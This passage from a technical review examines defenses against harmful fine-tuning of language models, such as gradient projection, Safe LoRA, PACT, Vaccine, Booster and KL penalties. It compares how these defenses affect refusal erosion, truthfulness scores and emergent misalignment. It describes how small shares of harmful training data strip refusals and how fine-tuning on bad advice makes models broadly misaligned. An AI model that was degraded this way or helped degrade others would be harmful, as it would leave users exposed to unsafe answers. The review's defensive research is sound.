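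The three views correspond to different values of r·t. If r·t is positive, keeping a step from weakening refusals also helps truthfulness, as expected under the single-mechanism view. If it is negative, the same protection hurts truthfulness. For example, if t were (−0.6, 0.8), projecting (−3, 4) would cut the movement toward truthfulness from 5 to 3.2. If the causes are separate, r·t should be close to zero and projection should barely affect truthfulness. Any two unrelated directions would give the same result, because they are almost always nearly perpendicular in a space with millions of dimensions.

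### Projecting gradients during training

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, project only when the customer's data conflict with safety. At each step they compute one gradient from the customer's examples, g_user, and another from a small set of harmful requests with safe answers, g_align. If g_user·g_align is negative, they replace the customer's gradient with

g′ = g_user − (g_user·g_align / ‖g_align‖²) g_align

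Otherwise they leave it unchanged. In both cases they then add a multiple of g_align, which trains the model to be safe. In the example above, SafeGrad would leave (3, 4) unchanged and project (−3, 4), so if the overlap is positive, the projection could only help truthfulness.

SafeGrad was tested on Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences on data that included 5% to 25% harmful examples. Across five mixtures, the model gave unsafe answers to an average of 49.4% of harmful requests after ordinary training. SafeGrad reduced this to 4.0% and lowered accuracy on the sentiment task by only 0.6 points.

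Projection accounts for only part of SafeGrad's improvement in safety. With 20% harmful data, ordinary training gave 54.1% unsafe answers, and mixing in safety examples without projection gave 32.7%. Adding projection, with an ordinary loss on the safety examples, brought the rate down to 11.7%. Yi and colleagues lowered it to 4.4% by replacing that loss with a KL penalty, which keeps the model's output probabilities on the safety examples close to the original model's. SafeGrad therefore combines a targeted defense, safety data and a constraint on change, and any effect on truthfulness could come from any of the three.

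SafeGrad's projection may also do little when the customer's data are harmless. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the fine-tuning and safety gradients at 0.02 for a dataset with no harmful examples and −0.16 for an entirely harmful one. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports instead that gradients from ordinary mathematics and coding data mostly conflict with the safety gradient too. Its method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), also projects only when the gradients conflict. SPF computes the safety gradient from a single example, a refusal to explain how to bypass safety checks, and removes that gradient's ten or so strongest directions in each weight matrix from the fine-tuning gradient.

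After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.5% without SPF and 1.9% with it. After mathematics training, the rates were 7.6% and 0%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, was 68.5% before the mathematics training, 69.2% after training without SPF and 69.0% after training with it. Since the score didn't fall even without SPF, the result doesn't show that SPF can prevent a loss of knowledge.

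### Guarding weights and features

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, correct the model after fine-tuning has finished. For each layer, they subtract the weights of the base model from those of the aligned model:

V = W_aligned − W_base

V records what alignment training changed. They then project the LoRA update ΔW onto the subspace that V spans:

ΔW′ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ ΔW

They do this only in layers where the original and projected updates differ by more than a chosen threshold, so the other layers keep their original updates.

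Safe LoRA keeps the part of an update that lies along the alignment directions, whereas SafeGrad removes that part when it conflicts with safety. If the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the truthfulness direction is (0.6, 0.8), Safe LoRA would project an update of (−3, 4) to (−3, 0). The projected update would weaken refusals as much as the original, and it would lower truthfulness by 1.8 instead of raising it by 1.4. Safe LoRA therefore depends on Hsu and colleagues' hypothesis that unsafe updates lie mostly outside the alignment subspace.

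Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. Safe LoRA lowered the ASR from 45.5% to 8.8%, and the summaries were almost as good as before. After training on harmful examples alone, the corrected model had an ASR of 3.03% and scored 6.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, compared with 3.03% and 6.31 for the original model. Every LoRA layer was projected in this experiment, so the correction may have erased most of the fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues also offer a faster formula, VVᵀ/‖V‖, which isn't a true projection because it rescales the parts it keeps. It could protect a model partly by shrinking the update.

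SaLoRA restricts the update while training is still going on. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, first trained a simple classifier to recognize harmful prompts and their safe answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat's internal features. The classifier's accuracy fell by more than 10% at each layer after ordinary LoRA training, which suggested that fine-tuning had altered the features that trigger refusals. To protect them, the team collected about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers, recorded each layer's outputs on them, and found the strongest directions U in those outputs. SaLoRA passes everything the trainable matrices produce through a fixed filter:

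added output = (I − UUᵀ) BAx

The filter removes any component along U, so the LoRA matrices cannot write to those directions. But these directions are not specific to refusal. The strongest directions in a layer's response to harmful prompts include those the layer uses for grammar, vocabulary and answering questions in general. Blocking them may protect truthfulness for reasons unrelated to refusal, or make the new task harder to learn.

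### Guarding a few words

A refusal also has a recognizable vocabulary. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, present PACT, a defense that protects the probabilities of about 50 tokens. To choose them, the team had an aligned version of Qwen2.5-7B answer harmful prompts and compared its next-token probabilities with those of the base model:

d(v) = average of [p_aligned(v) − p_base(v)]

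The average covers every position in every answer, and the tokens v with the highest scores become the safety tokens. The top ten include "I", "'m", "cannot" and "but". During fine-tuning, a KL penalty discourages departures from the aligned model's probabilities on these tokens but doesn't apply to any others.

The aligned model is less likely to refuse once it is partway through a harmful answer, which makes it a poor guide when the training data are harmful. PACT therefore blends in the predictions that the aligned model makes when given only the answer so far, without the user's request.

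On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on school mathematics with 10% harmful data, PACT lowered the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 71.3% to 9.3% and reduced accuracy by less than a point. Again, targeting the safety tokens was not the main reason for the improvement. In a test on news classification, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 73.0% with a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary, 69.0% with the penalty restricted to the safety tokens, and 51.5% with the tokens weighted by importance. Blending in the predictions made without the request lowered the rate to 10.5%.

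PACT's penalty could preserve abstention along with refusals, because a model might also use "I", "'m" and "cannot" to say that it doesn't know something. But the penalty could do this without preventing the model from forgetting facts, such as the name of a capital city. Wang and colleagues measured only task accuracy and attack success rate, so this remains a prediction.

### Truthfulness under the different defenses

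Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on commonsense questions, then repeated the training with 10% harmful examples added. The table shows each model's MC1 score on TruthfulQA and its attack success rate on AdvBench. "Supervised fine-tuning" is probably full fine-tuning, since the paper lists LoRA separately.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ASR, harmless data | MC1, harmless data | ASR, 10% harmful | MC1, 10% harmful |
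|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.8% | 34.8 | 0.8% | 34.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.2% | 34.6 | 86.0% | 34.5 |
| LoRA | 2.9% | 33.2 | 55.2% | 34.0 |
| Safe LoRA | 3.5% | 28.6 | 41.0% | 34.5 |
| SaLoRA | 1.4% | 34.7 | 12.1% | 27.5 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues' projection | 0.6% | 36.5 | 4.0% | 37.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning on harmful data removed most of the model's refusals but did not change its MC1 truthfulness score. SaLoRA preserved far more refusals, but MC1 fell by seven points. This looks like a double dissociation, in which refusal and truthfulness can each decline without a similar decline in the other. A single shared mechanism could not produce that pattern by itself.

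The SaLoRA result in this comparison is unreliable, though. The model scored 20.6% on the commonsense questions it had been trained on, where guessing among the five options would score 20%, and only 54.7% on a two-way sentiment test. It may have picked false answers and given few harmful ones because it had lost much of its general ability. After harmless training, SaLoRA kept its original TruthfulQA score (an MC1 of 34.7), but this is no more reassuring, because that model scored 19.7% on the commonsense questions and so had not learned the task.

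The result for supervised fine-tuning is more solid. The model did learn from the training, since its commonsense accuracy rose from 45.8% to 59.5%, and its MC1 stayed within a third of a point of the original. Losing refusals evidently doesn't make a model prefer popular misconceptions. This agrees with Betley and colleagues' finding that models trained to comply with harmful requests behave very differently from emergently misaligned ones, whose TruthfulQA scores did fall. But this is only a single dissociation, so refusal and truthfulness could still depend on one mechanism, with refusal failing at a lower threshold.

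The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with the same 10% of harmful data, are more favorable to shared protection.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ASR, 10% harmful | MC1, 10% harmful | Commonsense accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.2% | 47.3 | 74.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.0% | 47.6 | 77.8% |
| LoRA | 14.0% | 36.3 | 85.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 2.3% | 43.8 | 84.4% |
| SaLoRA | 49.8% | 22.5 | 19.3% |
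| Mahmoud and colleagues' projection | 0.0% | 50.2 | 84.9% |

LoRA training lowered the model's MC1 score by 11 points, and Safe LoRA recovered most of them. Safe LoRA also removed most of the harmful compliance on AdvBench and lowered commonsense accuracy by only one point, so a failure to learn the task doesn't explain the result. MC1 was 43.8 both after LoRA with harmless data and after Safe LoRA with harmful data. The correction seems to have undone the extra damage that the harmful examples did to truthfulness, along with most of the damage to refusals.

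The single-mechanism view predicts this kind of result for a targeted defense, but supervised fine-tuning again doesn't fit, because it produced a higher ASR than LoRA and no loss of MC1. The subspace that Safe LoRA uses also reflects everything the model learned in alignment training, including how to follow instructions and answer questions, so it may have protected truthfulness and refusals separately.

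### How far the comparison can be trusted

The Safe LoRA results differ so much between conditions that settings or chance may account for some of them. On Llama, MC1 dropped to 28.6 with harmless data but did not drop when the team added harmful data. The same harmless-data run scored 55.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, compared with 71.1% for plain LoRA. The two methods scored almost the same with harmful data. The report gives no range of results over repeated runs.

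Mahmoud and colleagues ran the competing defenses with their default settings, which may not suit some models. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tuned Safe LoRA's threshold between 0.1 and 1.0. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) used the default of 0.5 on two models trained on a mixture with 5% harmful data. Safe LoRA cut the ASR from 48.9% to 4.0% on Gemma-3-4B, but on Llama-3.2-3B the ASR went from 60.6% to 62.1%. In the PACT experiments, Safe LoRA helped after training on mathematics but left the StrongREJECT ASR above 90% after training on sentiment or news classification. Safe LoRA's failure in any one comparison is therefore weak evidence about projection in general.

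SaLoRA's collapse doesn't seem to be inherent to the method either. In Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B trained with SaLoRA learned to follow detailed instructions almost as well as with plain LoRA. It scored 72.4% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 72.0% before training. The safety results were poor, with ASRs of 40.6% on Llama and 54.6% on Gemma. ARC-Challenge gives only indirect evidence about truthfulness, and plain LoRA hadn't lowered the Llama score, so this result can't show whether SaLoRA would prevent a drop.

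Some of Mahmoud and colleagues' arithmetic is also wrong. They report an average of 56.15% on seven reasoning and classification tests for supervised fine-tuning with harmless data, but the seven scores average about 68.7%, so their stated gain of 19 points over that baseline should be about six. This doesn't affect the TruthfulQA scores, which they report separately.

Those scores measure only resistance to misconceptions. A model could keep its MC1 score while forgetting obscure facts or inventing answers to questions it used to leave unanswered. The comparison also doesn't count refusals of harmless requests.

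### Separating refusal from falsehood

Mahmoud and colleagues' defense did best on MC1 in all four conditions. It is based on their view that some attention heads promote both refusals and false answers. Protecting those heads completely would also preserve the false answers, so the team tried to find the refusal signal within them.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of the attention layers. They then looked for the features most responsible for refusals, using about 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, and those most responsible for wrong answers, using 500 commonsense questions paired with incorrect options. After discarding the features that appeared in both groups, they were left with a set specific to refusal. These features span a subspace S, and at every training step the team removed the part of the gradient that lies in it:

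g′ = g − Π_S(g)

Π_S(g) is the projection of g onto S. Unlike SafeGrad, this method always projects, whether the step would weaken or strengthen refusals. It does not protect the features linked to wrong answers, so training can still suppress them.

A control experiment supports the choice of features. When the team protected 100 randomly chosen features per layer instead, Llama trained with harmful data had an AdvBench ASR of 40.0%, compared with 4.0% when they protected the refusal features. Commonsense accuracy was nearly the same, at 82.6% with random features and 82.0% with refusal features, so protecting the refusal features didn't lower the ASR by stopping the model from learning. On Qwen, the ASR was 12.9% with random features and 0% with the selected ones.

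The paper does not report TruthfulQA scores for the random features, so the more important half of the control is missing. If random features also kept MC1 high, the benefit would come from restricting training in general. If only the refusal features did, refusal and truthfulness would be more closely linked than the method assumes.

On Llama, the gain from 34.8 to 36.5 amounts to about 14 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions and is no larger than the expected sampling error. The clearest benefit is on Qwen with harmful data, where plain LoRA scored 36.3 and the projection scored 50.2. But the projection scored lower on Qwen with harmless data (49.3), and the same was true on Llama. A model learns nothing about common misconceptions from harmful instructions, so better knowledge is unlikely to explain the higher scores with harmful data. A preserved habit of hedging and negation might explain them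 better, given the stylistic cues in the test.

These results are compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' view that refusal and truthfulness conflict, but they don't confirm it. The table would look much the same if the two were unrelated and the method guarded refusal without affecting truthfulness.

### Whether refusals have a subspace of their own

These defenses assume that researchers can find directions specific to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this in five Llama and Qwen models. They took the difference between the aligned and base weights, as Safe LoRA does, and found its strongest directions. They also derived directions from models they trained only on safe answers to sensitive prompts.

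Researchers kept only the part of a fine-tuning update that lay along the strongest directions. Mathematics training then improved mathematics more than it did along random directions, and harmful training made the model more harmful. Any training seemed to have large effects along these directions. The researchers then fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data and removed these directions from the update. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability, and the trade-off was no worse when they removed random directions instead.

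They also compared the subspaces that different kinds of training use. The strongest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics training. If safety had its own subspace, harmful training should instead overlap heavily with alignment training, since the two push the same behavior in opposite directions. Activations showed a similar pattern, with two sets of harmful prompts sometimes having less in common with each other than with mathematics problems.

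If Ponkshe and colleagues are right, a defense built on directions tied to refusal constrains fine-tuning in general, and its success would be almost no evidence that losses of safety and truthfulness have a common cause.

Later experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest the opposite, though they are not a direct reply. In Llama, the ten strongest directions accounted for 85% of the safety gradient (measured by squared size), compared with 45% of the mathematics gradient and 35% of the coding gradient. Removing about ten directions prevented nearly all the loss of refusals, with mathematics accuracy at 84.7% instead of 84.9%. Removing 100 or more reduced accuracy noticeably. Mahmoud and colleagues' control is further evidence that a well-chosen subspace can protect refusals with little loss of task performance.

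The two sides measured different things. Ponkshe and colleagues removed a fixed subspace from a finished update, while Zhang and colleagues recalculated theirs at every step and acted only when there was a conflict. Even if safety uses only ten directions, those could all lie within the directions that other tasks use. Some of the difference in subspace size may come from the data, because refusals are short and similar, and one example's gradient for a weight matrix can't span more directions than the example has tokens.

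The experiments suggest that fixed subspaces derived from alignment training are poor guides to refusal, but that a defense can still find useful directions by checking for conflict during fine-tuning. None of the experiments measured truthfulness. Zhang and colleagues' method would be a good one to test first, because it reduces task performance so little that a change in factual forgetting or abstention would be hard to attribute to reduced learning.

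### Projection against emergent misalignment

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses projection to keep the model from acquiring a bad trait, which is also the aim of preventative steering. SafeGrad and SaLoRA, by contrast, protect something the model already does well. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, CAFT identifies features linked to misaligned behavior and constrains training so that it doesn't reinforce them.

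Guarding refusals is unlikely to be enough against emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues' misaligned model had largely intact refusals, so a defense that checked only for damage to refusals might have found little to correct.

CAFT could also test the single-mechanism view more cleanly than the refusal defenses do. If a shared persona causes all three harms, blocking its features while training on bad medical advice should preserve refusals and honesty as well as good conduct. Blocking the same features while training on new, harmless facts should not reduce factual forgetting, which the persona account doesn't explain. Both experiments would again need a control that blocks random features.

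## Defenses that train the model to withstand perturbation

Perturbation-aware alignment disturbs the model's activations or weights during alignment training. The developer pays for this once, whereas a defense applied during fine-tuning makes every customer's job more expensive. Researchers have tested perturbation-aware methods mainly for harmful answers and task accuracy, so most conclusions about truthfulness rest on reasoning about how the methods work.

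### Alignment under the worst small shift

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) aligned Llama-2-7B on harmful prompts with safe answers, then fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of sentences, with some harmful data mixed in. They ran the alignment prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and measured how far the outputs of its attention layers had moved. The outputs moved further when the data contained more harmful examples, and the model's loss on the safe answers rose too. The team calls this movement harmful embedding drift and suspects that it breaks refusals.

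Vaccine imitates the drift during alignment. Its objective is

min_w max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} (1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; w, ε)

Here w is the model's weights, xᵢ is one of N harmful prompts, yᵢ is its safe answer, and ε is a shift added to the layers' outputs, with a total size of at most ρ. The inner maximization finds the shift that most increases the loss on the safe answers. The outer minimization adjusts the weights so the model gives those answers despite the shift.

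Finding the exact worst shift would take too long, so Vaccine treats the loss as a straight line near the current activations. The worst shift then follows the gradient:

ε_ℓ = ρ · ∇_ℓ L / ‖∇L‖

∇_ℓ L is the gradient with respect to the output of layer ℓ, and ‖∇L‖ is the combined length of the gradients for all layers. Each training step needs one pass to find the shift and another to update the weights with the shift in place, so alignment takes about twice as long.

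Suppose a layer outputs a single number e, and the model refuses a harmful request with probability 1/(1 + exp(−a·e)), where a is the weight on e in later layers. The two models below are invented, and ρ is 0.8. Lowering e makes refusal less likely, which raises the loss, so the gradient of the loss is negative (−0.072 for model A). Dividing the gradient by its length gives −1, and multiplying by ρ gives the worst shift, −0.8.

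| | a | e | Refusal probability | Loss | e after the shift | Refusal probability after the shift | Loss after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 1 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.2 | 69.0% | 0.371 |
| Model B | 1 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 3.2 | 96.1% | 0.040 |

Ordinary alignment gives both models the same loss. Vaccine favors model B, whose refusals barely depend on a small change in e.

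Larger shifts during alignment made Llama-2-7B more resistant. When Huang and colleagues raised ρ from 0.01 to 10, the ASR (which these papers call the harmful score) after fine-tuning with 10% harmful data fell from 54.4% to 44.2%. Accuracy on the two-way sentiment task also fell, from 94.4% to 89.0%. Random shifts worked less well. The strongest random noise lowered the ASR to 16.6% but also lowered sentiment accuracy to 46.6%, no better than guessing.

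### Booster and its successors

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, disturb the weights instead of the activations, and they use harmful answers as well as safe ones. Booster minimizes

f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖) ]

where f is the loss on safe answers, h is the loss on harmful answers, α is the size of a simulated step of harmful fine-tuning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The part in brackets is the amount by which that step would lower the harmful loss. For a small step it is roughly α‖∇h(w)‖, so the penalty moves the model to a place where the harmful loss is nearly flat and harmful data have little immediate effect.

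The table compares the two methods with ordinary alignment. The last row gives the average over four fine-tuning tasks, from tests in *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026). The other rows use the sentiment task.

| Source | Model | Harmful share of data | ASR, ordinary alignment | ASR, Vaccine | ASR, Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vaccine* | Llama-2-7B | 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% | n/a |
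| *Booster* | Llama-2-7B | 10% | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| *Booster* | Gemma-2-9B | 10% | 64.3% | 45.0% | 11.2% |
| *Booster* | Qwen2-7B | 10% | 25.5% | 16.8% | 1.6% |
| *Antibody* | Llama-2-7B | 20% | 33.6% | 40.9% | 19.0% |

Booster did much better than Vaccine in every direct comparison, and in the *Antibody* tests Vaccine did worse than ordinary alignment. Neither method protects well against longer training. When the customer's dataset grew from 1,000 to 2,500 examples, Booster's ASR on Llama-2-7B rose from 8.3% to 50.9%, and Vaccine's reached 73.8%, close to the 75.3% for ordinary alignment. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found in *Panacea* that Vaccine only slows the damage, so they instead add a perturbation to the weights after fine-tuning.

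*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that both methods also need careful tuning. Changing Booster's α from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the ASR from 8.3% to 72.4%.

Several later methods build on these two. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) saves memory by shifting only selected layers. Antibody adjusts the strength of a Booster-like penalty at each step, then during fine-tuning gives less weight to examples where the model assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to the target answer. It lowered the average ASR in the last row's tests to 7.0%, but perturbation-aware alignment accounted for only part of the reduction. On mathematics data with 20% harmful examples, flattening the harmful loss lowered the ASR from 23.9% to 13.0%. Reweighting the examples then lowered it to 4.4%, and extra training on refusals to 1.2%.

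The newest successor is BECON, from *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026). Earlier work tried to slow harmful training by giving the harmful loss much sharper curvature in some directions than in others, which makes it hard to minimize. Nguyen and colleagues prove bounds showing that the loss can still fall quickly if its gradient is large. BECON is therefore designed to produce both uneven curvature and a small gradient at the starting point.

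*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combined Vaccine's shifts with Booster's penalty. The combination produced the least harmful content by one moderation score, but Booster alone kept the most refusals, at five of ten prompts. If this difference is real, the two kinds of perturbation protect different aspects of safety. However, the test used only those ten prompts and one run per method.

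### Whether the protection could extend to truthfulness

None of these papers appears to report TruthfulQA scores, factual forgetting, abstention or emergent misalignment after fine-tuning. Kaczér and colleagues tested five defenses against emergent misalignment, but perturbation-aware alignment was not among them.

The training objectives of these defenses give little reason to expect them to protect facts. Vaccine trains the model to keep its safe answers to harmful prompts under the shift that would most disrupt those answers. A shift that made the model place Milan in Greece might lie in a different direction, and the training would not prepare the model for it. Booster makes harmful answers harder to learn but still lets the model learn other things. After harmless fine-tuning, a model trained with Booster had a sentiment accuracy of 92.9%, compared with 81.5% for one with ordinary alignment.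 If Booster also leaves new facts as easy to learn, they should interfere with old ones about as much as they would without it.

Vaccine might still protect truthfulness if it makes the layers' outputs more stable in general. Huang and colleagues found less drift in a Vaccine model than in an ordinarily aligned one, but they measured it only on the alignment data. Repeating the measurement on factual questions would show whether the stability is general. Abstention seems more likely to benefit than factual memory because it resembles refusing. But the Llama-2-7B model in these experiments was a pre-trained model aligned only on safe answers to harmful prompts, so it may have had little trained abstention to preserve.

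A flatter loss could even be unhelpful against emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that broad misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution for a model to learn than misalignment confined to the training topic. A method that favors stable solutions in general might therefore favor broad misalignment. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned on other topics, and found no meaningful difference.

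Booster is more selective, since it flattens only the loss on harmful answers to harmful requests. Data that cause emergent misalignment often contain bad answers to innocent questions, which Booster's harmful dataset doesn't cover. Adding such answers to that dataset would be a simple test of whether Booster can prevent broad misalignment.

A developer could also include examples of truthfulness in the alignment data. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) describes training models on fact-checked false claims paired with corrections, mixed with ordinary questions and answers. Despite the paper's title, the method uses no perturbation. TruthfulQA accuracy rose by an average of 12.4 points across four models, though some of the gain may come from the benchmark's stylistic cues, since corrections often contain negations. None of the paper's three experiments includes later fine-tuning,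 so they don't show whether the gain would last. A developer could test this by applying Vaccine's perturbations while training on such corrections, then fine-tuning on unrelated data.

### Perturbation during fine-tuning

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced safety-aware probing (SAP) in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*. SAP applies its perturbation while the model is learning the customer's task. When they fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca's ordinary instructions, the loss on harmful answers also fell. In many layers, the direction that improved the task had a cosine similarity above 0.3 with the direction that made the model more harmful.

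SAP tries to make the harmful direction less useful for the task. At each step it does the following:

1. It compares the losses on safe and harmful answers to the same requests and uses the gradient to find a small weight change, ΔW, that would make the model more harmful.
2. It computes how much that change would raise the task loss when a shift V is added to the activations of some layers: D(V) = L_task(W + ΔW, V) − L_task(W, V).
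3. Starting from V = 0, it takes one step that increases D, so V = β∇D(0), where β is the step size.
4. It updates the real weights on the customer's data with V in place: W ← W − η∇L_task(W, V), where η is the learning rate.

ΔW is only hypothetical, and SAP discards V after each step, so the finished model runs without V. Vaccine trains the model to give safe answers under a shift that threatens them, whereas SAP trains it on the customer's examples under a shift meant to steer the update away from harm. This resembles preventative steering, but SAP computes a new shift at every step instead of using a fixed vector for a trait.

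Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models on Alpaca. The average attack success rate was 32.5% before fine-tuning, 37.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 23.1% after fine-tuning with safety-aware probing (SAP). Vaccine and Booster, which they adapted to this setting, reached 29.2% and 27.6%. Models fine-tuned with SAP gave answers as similar to the reference answers as those from ordinary fine-tuning, but each training step took about 2.5 times as long. Wu and colleagues didn't test truthfulness.

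### SAP's truthfulness scores

Mahmoud and colleagues compared defenses, including SAP, on TruthfulQA. The table shows SAP alongside plain LoRA. ARC-Easy is a set of simple school science questions not used in training.

| Model and training data | Method | AdvBench ASR | MC1 | Commonsense accuracy | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Before fine-tuning | 0.8% | 34.8 | 45.8% | 73.2% |
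| Llama, harmless | LoRA | 2.9% | 33.2 | 80.8% | 80.0% |
| Llama, harmless | SAP | 14.0% | 27.5 | 67.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama, 10% harmful | LoRA | 55.2% | 34.0 | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Llama, 10% harmful | SAP | 2.9% | 26.6 | 75.4% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before fine-tuning | 0.2% | 47.3 | 74.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen, harmless | LoRA | 0.6% | 43.8 | 85.0% | 74.2% |
| Qwen, harmless | SAP | 0.6% | 41.0 | 81.3% | 66.1% |
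| Qwen, 10% harmful | LoRA | 14.0% | 36.3 | 85.4% | 74.4% |
| Qwen, 10% harmful | SAP | 0.4% | 37.9 | 81.4% | 70.5% |

When Llama was fine-tuned on harmful data, SAP prevented nearly all of the loss in refusals, but MC1 fell by about eight points, while plain LoRA barely changed MC1. We would expect this result under the second view, that protecting refusals makes a model less truthful.

The results from harmless training suggest that SAP lowered Llama's truthfulness through some kind of damage to the model rather than through stronger refusals. After that training, SAP left Llama with more refusal erosion than plain LoRA did, yet MC1 was almost as low as in the other condition. If stronger refusals were the cause, MC1 should have fallen less when refusals weakened. Llama's score on ARC-Easy also fell by 17 to 18 points in both conditions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it scored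 exactly 61.79% both times, down from 82.0%. SaLoRA's collapsed Qwen model had the same score after harmless training, which suggests that each of the three models gave the same answer to nearly every question.

SAP's default settings may be partly responsible, because Wu and colleagues developed SAP on models other than Llama-3, including Llama-2. When they fine-tuned Llama-2 on BoolQ itself, the model scored 76.5% with SAP and 77.2% with ordinary training. Repeating the Llama-3 experiment with random shifts of the same size would show whether any disturbance during training lowers MC1 this much.

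The Qwen results are easier to interpret because the model learned its task and improved on ARC-Easy. With harmful data, SAP protected refusals almost completely, keeping the ASR at 0.4%. It did very little to preserve resistance to misconceptions, as MC1 fell by 9.4 points, compared with 11 for plain LoRA.

On the same model and data, Safe LoRA preserved fewer refusals than SAP, with an ASR of 15.3% on StrongREJECT against SAP's 5.8%, but its MC1 was about six points higher. Both models had learned the task, so this double dissociation is better evidence against a single mechanism than SaLoRA's collapse on Llama. However, the comparison uses only one run of each defense, and a side effect specific to SAP may have lowered its MC1.

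These scores can't show how Vaccine or Booster would affect truthfulness, because those methods leave the customer's fine-tuning unchanged. Testing them would require aligning a model with each method and measuring its factual accuracy and abstention before and after the customer's fine-tuning. The measurement before fine-tuning matters because strong perturbation during alignment might itself make a model less accurate.

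## Defenses that keep the model close to its original

With a general constraint, the developer keeps a copy of the original model and penalizes or prevents changes that move the fine-tuned model away from it. The developer doesn't have to find the part of the model that produces refusals. In principle, this should preserve facts, abstention and good conduct as well as refusals, but how well it works depends largely on whether the constraint applies to the model's weights, activations or output probabilities.

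### Weights, activations and outputs

Most of these methods add a penalty to the ordinary training loss, L_task. In the formulas below, θ denotes the weights being trained, θ₀ the original weights, and λ the strength of the penalty.

L2 regularization, the simplest penalty on weights, grows with the squared distance between the new weights and the old ones:

L = L_task + λ Σₖ (θₖ − θ₀ₖ)²

This treats every weight k alike. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, also takes account of how important each weight is:

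L = L_task + λ Σₖ Fₖ (θₖ − θ₀ₖ)²

The Fisher information Fₖ estimates how strongly the model's predictions on an earlier task depend on weight k. Calculating it requires examples of the behavior the developer wants to preserve.

Freezing is stricter, because it stops some weights from changing at all. Each training step multiplies the gradient by a mask m, which is 1 for trainable weights and 0 for frozen ones:

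θ ← θ − η (m ⊙ ∇L_task)

Here η is the learning rate and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

LDIFS (ℓ2 distance in feature space), which Mukhoti and colleagues proposed in 2024, constrains activations instead:

L = L_task + λ ‖x(θ) − x(θ₀)‖²

x is a long list of the activations at selected layers for every token of a training example.

A KL penalty constrains only the outputs. The weights and activations can change freely as long as the model's probabilities for the next token stay close to the original ones:

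L = L_task + λ KL(p₀ ‖ p), where KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ_y p₀(y) log( p₀(y) / p(y) )

p₀(y) is the original model's probability for token y, and p(y) is the fine-tuned model's.

Suppose the original model responds to an unanswerable question with "I don't know" with probability 0.7 and with an invented answer with probability 0.3. Fine-tuning changes these to 0.2 and 0.8. Treating each response as a single token, the divergence is

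0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) = 0.877 − 0.294 ≈ 0.58 nats

A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms. If the invented answer is a training target, the same change lowers the task loss by 0.98, from −ln 0.3 to −ln 0.8. With λ = 1, the penalty cancels more than half of that gain. The total loss is lowest when the invented answer has a probability of

(1 + 0.3λ) / (1 + λ)

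which is 0.65 for λ = 1 and 0.94 for λ = 0.1. The penalty therefore produces a compromise between the training data and the original model, and a weak penalty leaves the data mostly in control.

### Emergent misalignment and the cost to learning

Kaczér and colleagues compared a KL penalty with LDIFS, calculating both on the customer's training examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one pass over 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly bad legal, medical or security advice. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions, which measures emergent misalignment, and to held-out questions from the training subject, which measures how well the model learned what the data taught.

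| Training data | General: no defense | General: KL | General: LDIFS | Training subject: no defense | Training subject: KL | Training subject: LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 53.0% |
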